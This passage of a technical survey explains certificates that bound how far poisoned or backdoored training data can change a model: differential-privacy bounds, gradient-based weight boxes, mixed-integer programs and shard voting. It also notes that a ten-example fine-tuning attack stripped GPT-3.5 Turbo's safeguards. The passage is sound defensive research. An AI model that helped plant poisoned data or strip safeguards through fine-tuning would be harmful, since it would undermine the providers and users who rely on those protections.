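The group bound is loose because it uses a single pair of ε and δ. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses the whole curve of possible pairs. The gain is easy to see for a single addition of Gaussian noise, where the limit has the same form as in the smoothing theorem for weights:

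$$p_k\ \le\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_0)+k\mu\big).$$

Here μ is how far one example can shift the result, in standard deviations of the noise. A value of μ = 0.268 corresponds to ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. For ten bad examples, this formula limits the probability of the one-in-a-million event to 1.9%, compared with 15% from the group bound. The formula needs the factor $k$ because ten examples can shift the gradient ten times as far as one. According to the 2026 paper, an earlier analysis of DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues left out this factor, which made its certificates too optimistic.

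The experiments certified image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the certificates weakened with more epochs of training. The method also requires training many models to estimate how often each answer occurs. A provider that trains only once gets a weaker guarantee, because the probability in the bound is an average over the training noise. The finished model may be worse than that average, as may a single noisy copy of a smoothed model. The provider must also assume a value for $p_0$ if its only dataset may already be contaminated.

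Other methods limit both the number of bad examples and how much each may differ from the original. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines these limits with limits on changes to labels and test inputs. Its framework covers classifiers. For a fine-tuning file, a limit on the size of each change would help only if an attacker were editing existing examples and couldn't add new ones.

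### Weights that poisoned training can reach

A provider can also certify ordinary training, without an ensemble or added noise. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute a box that contains every set of weights that training could reach with up to $n$ bad examples in each batch. The provider can then use interval arithmetic to check the model's answers over the whole box. This box follows from the training run, whereas in *Provably Safe Model Updates* the provider chooses the box and forces training to stay inside it.

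Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1 on a batch of ten examples, each with a gradient of 0.2. Clipping keeps every gradient between −1 and 1. If one example may be bad, the other nine gradients sum to 1.8, so the average gradient lies between (1.8 − 1)/10 = 0.08 and (1.8 + 1)/10 = 0.28. After one step, the weight is between −0.028 and −0.008. In the next step, even the clean examples have uncertain gradients, because they depend on the weight. The range of possible weights therefore keeps widening, partly because of new bad examples and partly because of uncertainty from earlier steps.

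The calculation chooses the most harmful examples separately for each weight, although no real set of examples could be the worst for every weight. This makes the bound sound but loose. Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer epochs than usual to get informative results. The bounds also weakened as networks became wider or deeper, and they were particularly loose for cross-entropy loss with many classes. Language models train with this loss, with each token in the vocabulary as a class.

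The experiments used small networks. One predicted household electricity use and had a single hidden layer of 50 units. Another classified retinal scans, and fine-tuning changed its dense layer of 100 units but not its two convolutional layers. In each batch of 6,000 scans, about 600 wrong labels were enough to lower the guaranteed accuracy to that of the model before fine-tuning. The third network, PilotNet, predicted steering angles for a car, and fine-tuning changed only its dense layers.

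Training usually took less than twice as long with the calculation. In a comparison on MNIST with wrong labels, however, partition aggregation gave equal or better certificates in every setting, although it needed 3,000 models.

Later work makes the boxes tighter but takes much more computation. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes the entire training run as one mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables. This accounts for the same bad examples affecting every weight. But the program needs a copy of all the weights for each training step, which would be 760 billion variables for 100 steps of training Qwen2.5-7B. Solving such programs is NP-hard in general, and this one can't represent cross-entropy loss exactly. The paper offers looser versions that are easier to solve and can split the run into shorter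 windows. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) also uses mixed-integer programming to compute exact limits on the weights, and reports better certified accuracy than looser methods.

### When the customer supplies the dataset

All these certificates compare the trained model with one trained only on the examples left after the harmful ones are removed. If a customer who may be hostile uploads the entire file, the provider can't assume that any of it is clean. For example, the attack that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards used ten examples, all of them harmful.

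Voting and gradient-based certificates both fail when every training example may be harmful. With voting, the attacker controls all the votes. With gradient-based certificates, the box contains all the weights that the clipped updates could produce, so the certificate gives only the original limit set by the number of steps and the learning rate.

Differential privacy still gives a bound, because one can remove examples until the file is empty. Training on an empty file leaves the original model with some random noise in its weights, and a provider can test that model in advance. For a file of ten examples, the table above applies. For 1,000 examples, limiting the total growth factor to 1,000 requires an ε of about 0.007, even if δ is zero. Like a cap on output divergence, this limit also restricts what the customer can teach the model.

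Fine-tuning on ordinary data such as Alpaca can weaken a model's refusals even if nobody has planted harmful examples in it. A poisoning certificate could show that a few planted examples didn't weaken them further, but its baseline would be the model already weakened by the ordinary data.

The certificates suit jobs in which the party training the model trusts most of the data, such as a provider's own safety training. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organizations often collect instruction data from crowd workers or open-source communities and have difficulty vetting it, which allows attackers to slip in malicious examples. The certificates also suit jobs in which an honest customer's file includes text from the web or from the customer's own users. They protect the customer from those third parties, but they don't protect the provider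 from the customer.

A company that tunes one shared model on feedback from many users could also assign shards by user instead of by example. One malicious user would then control one vote, no matter how many examples they submitted, and 20 shards could withstand up to nine such users. But the company would have to stop a single attacker from opening ten accounts.
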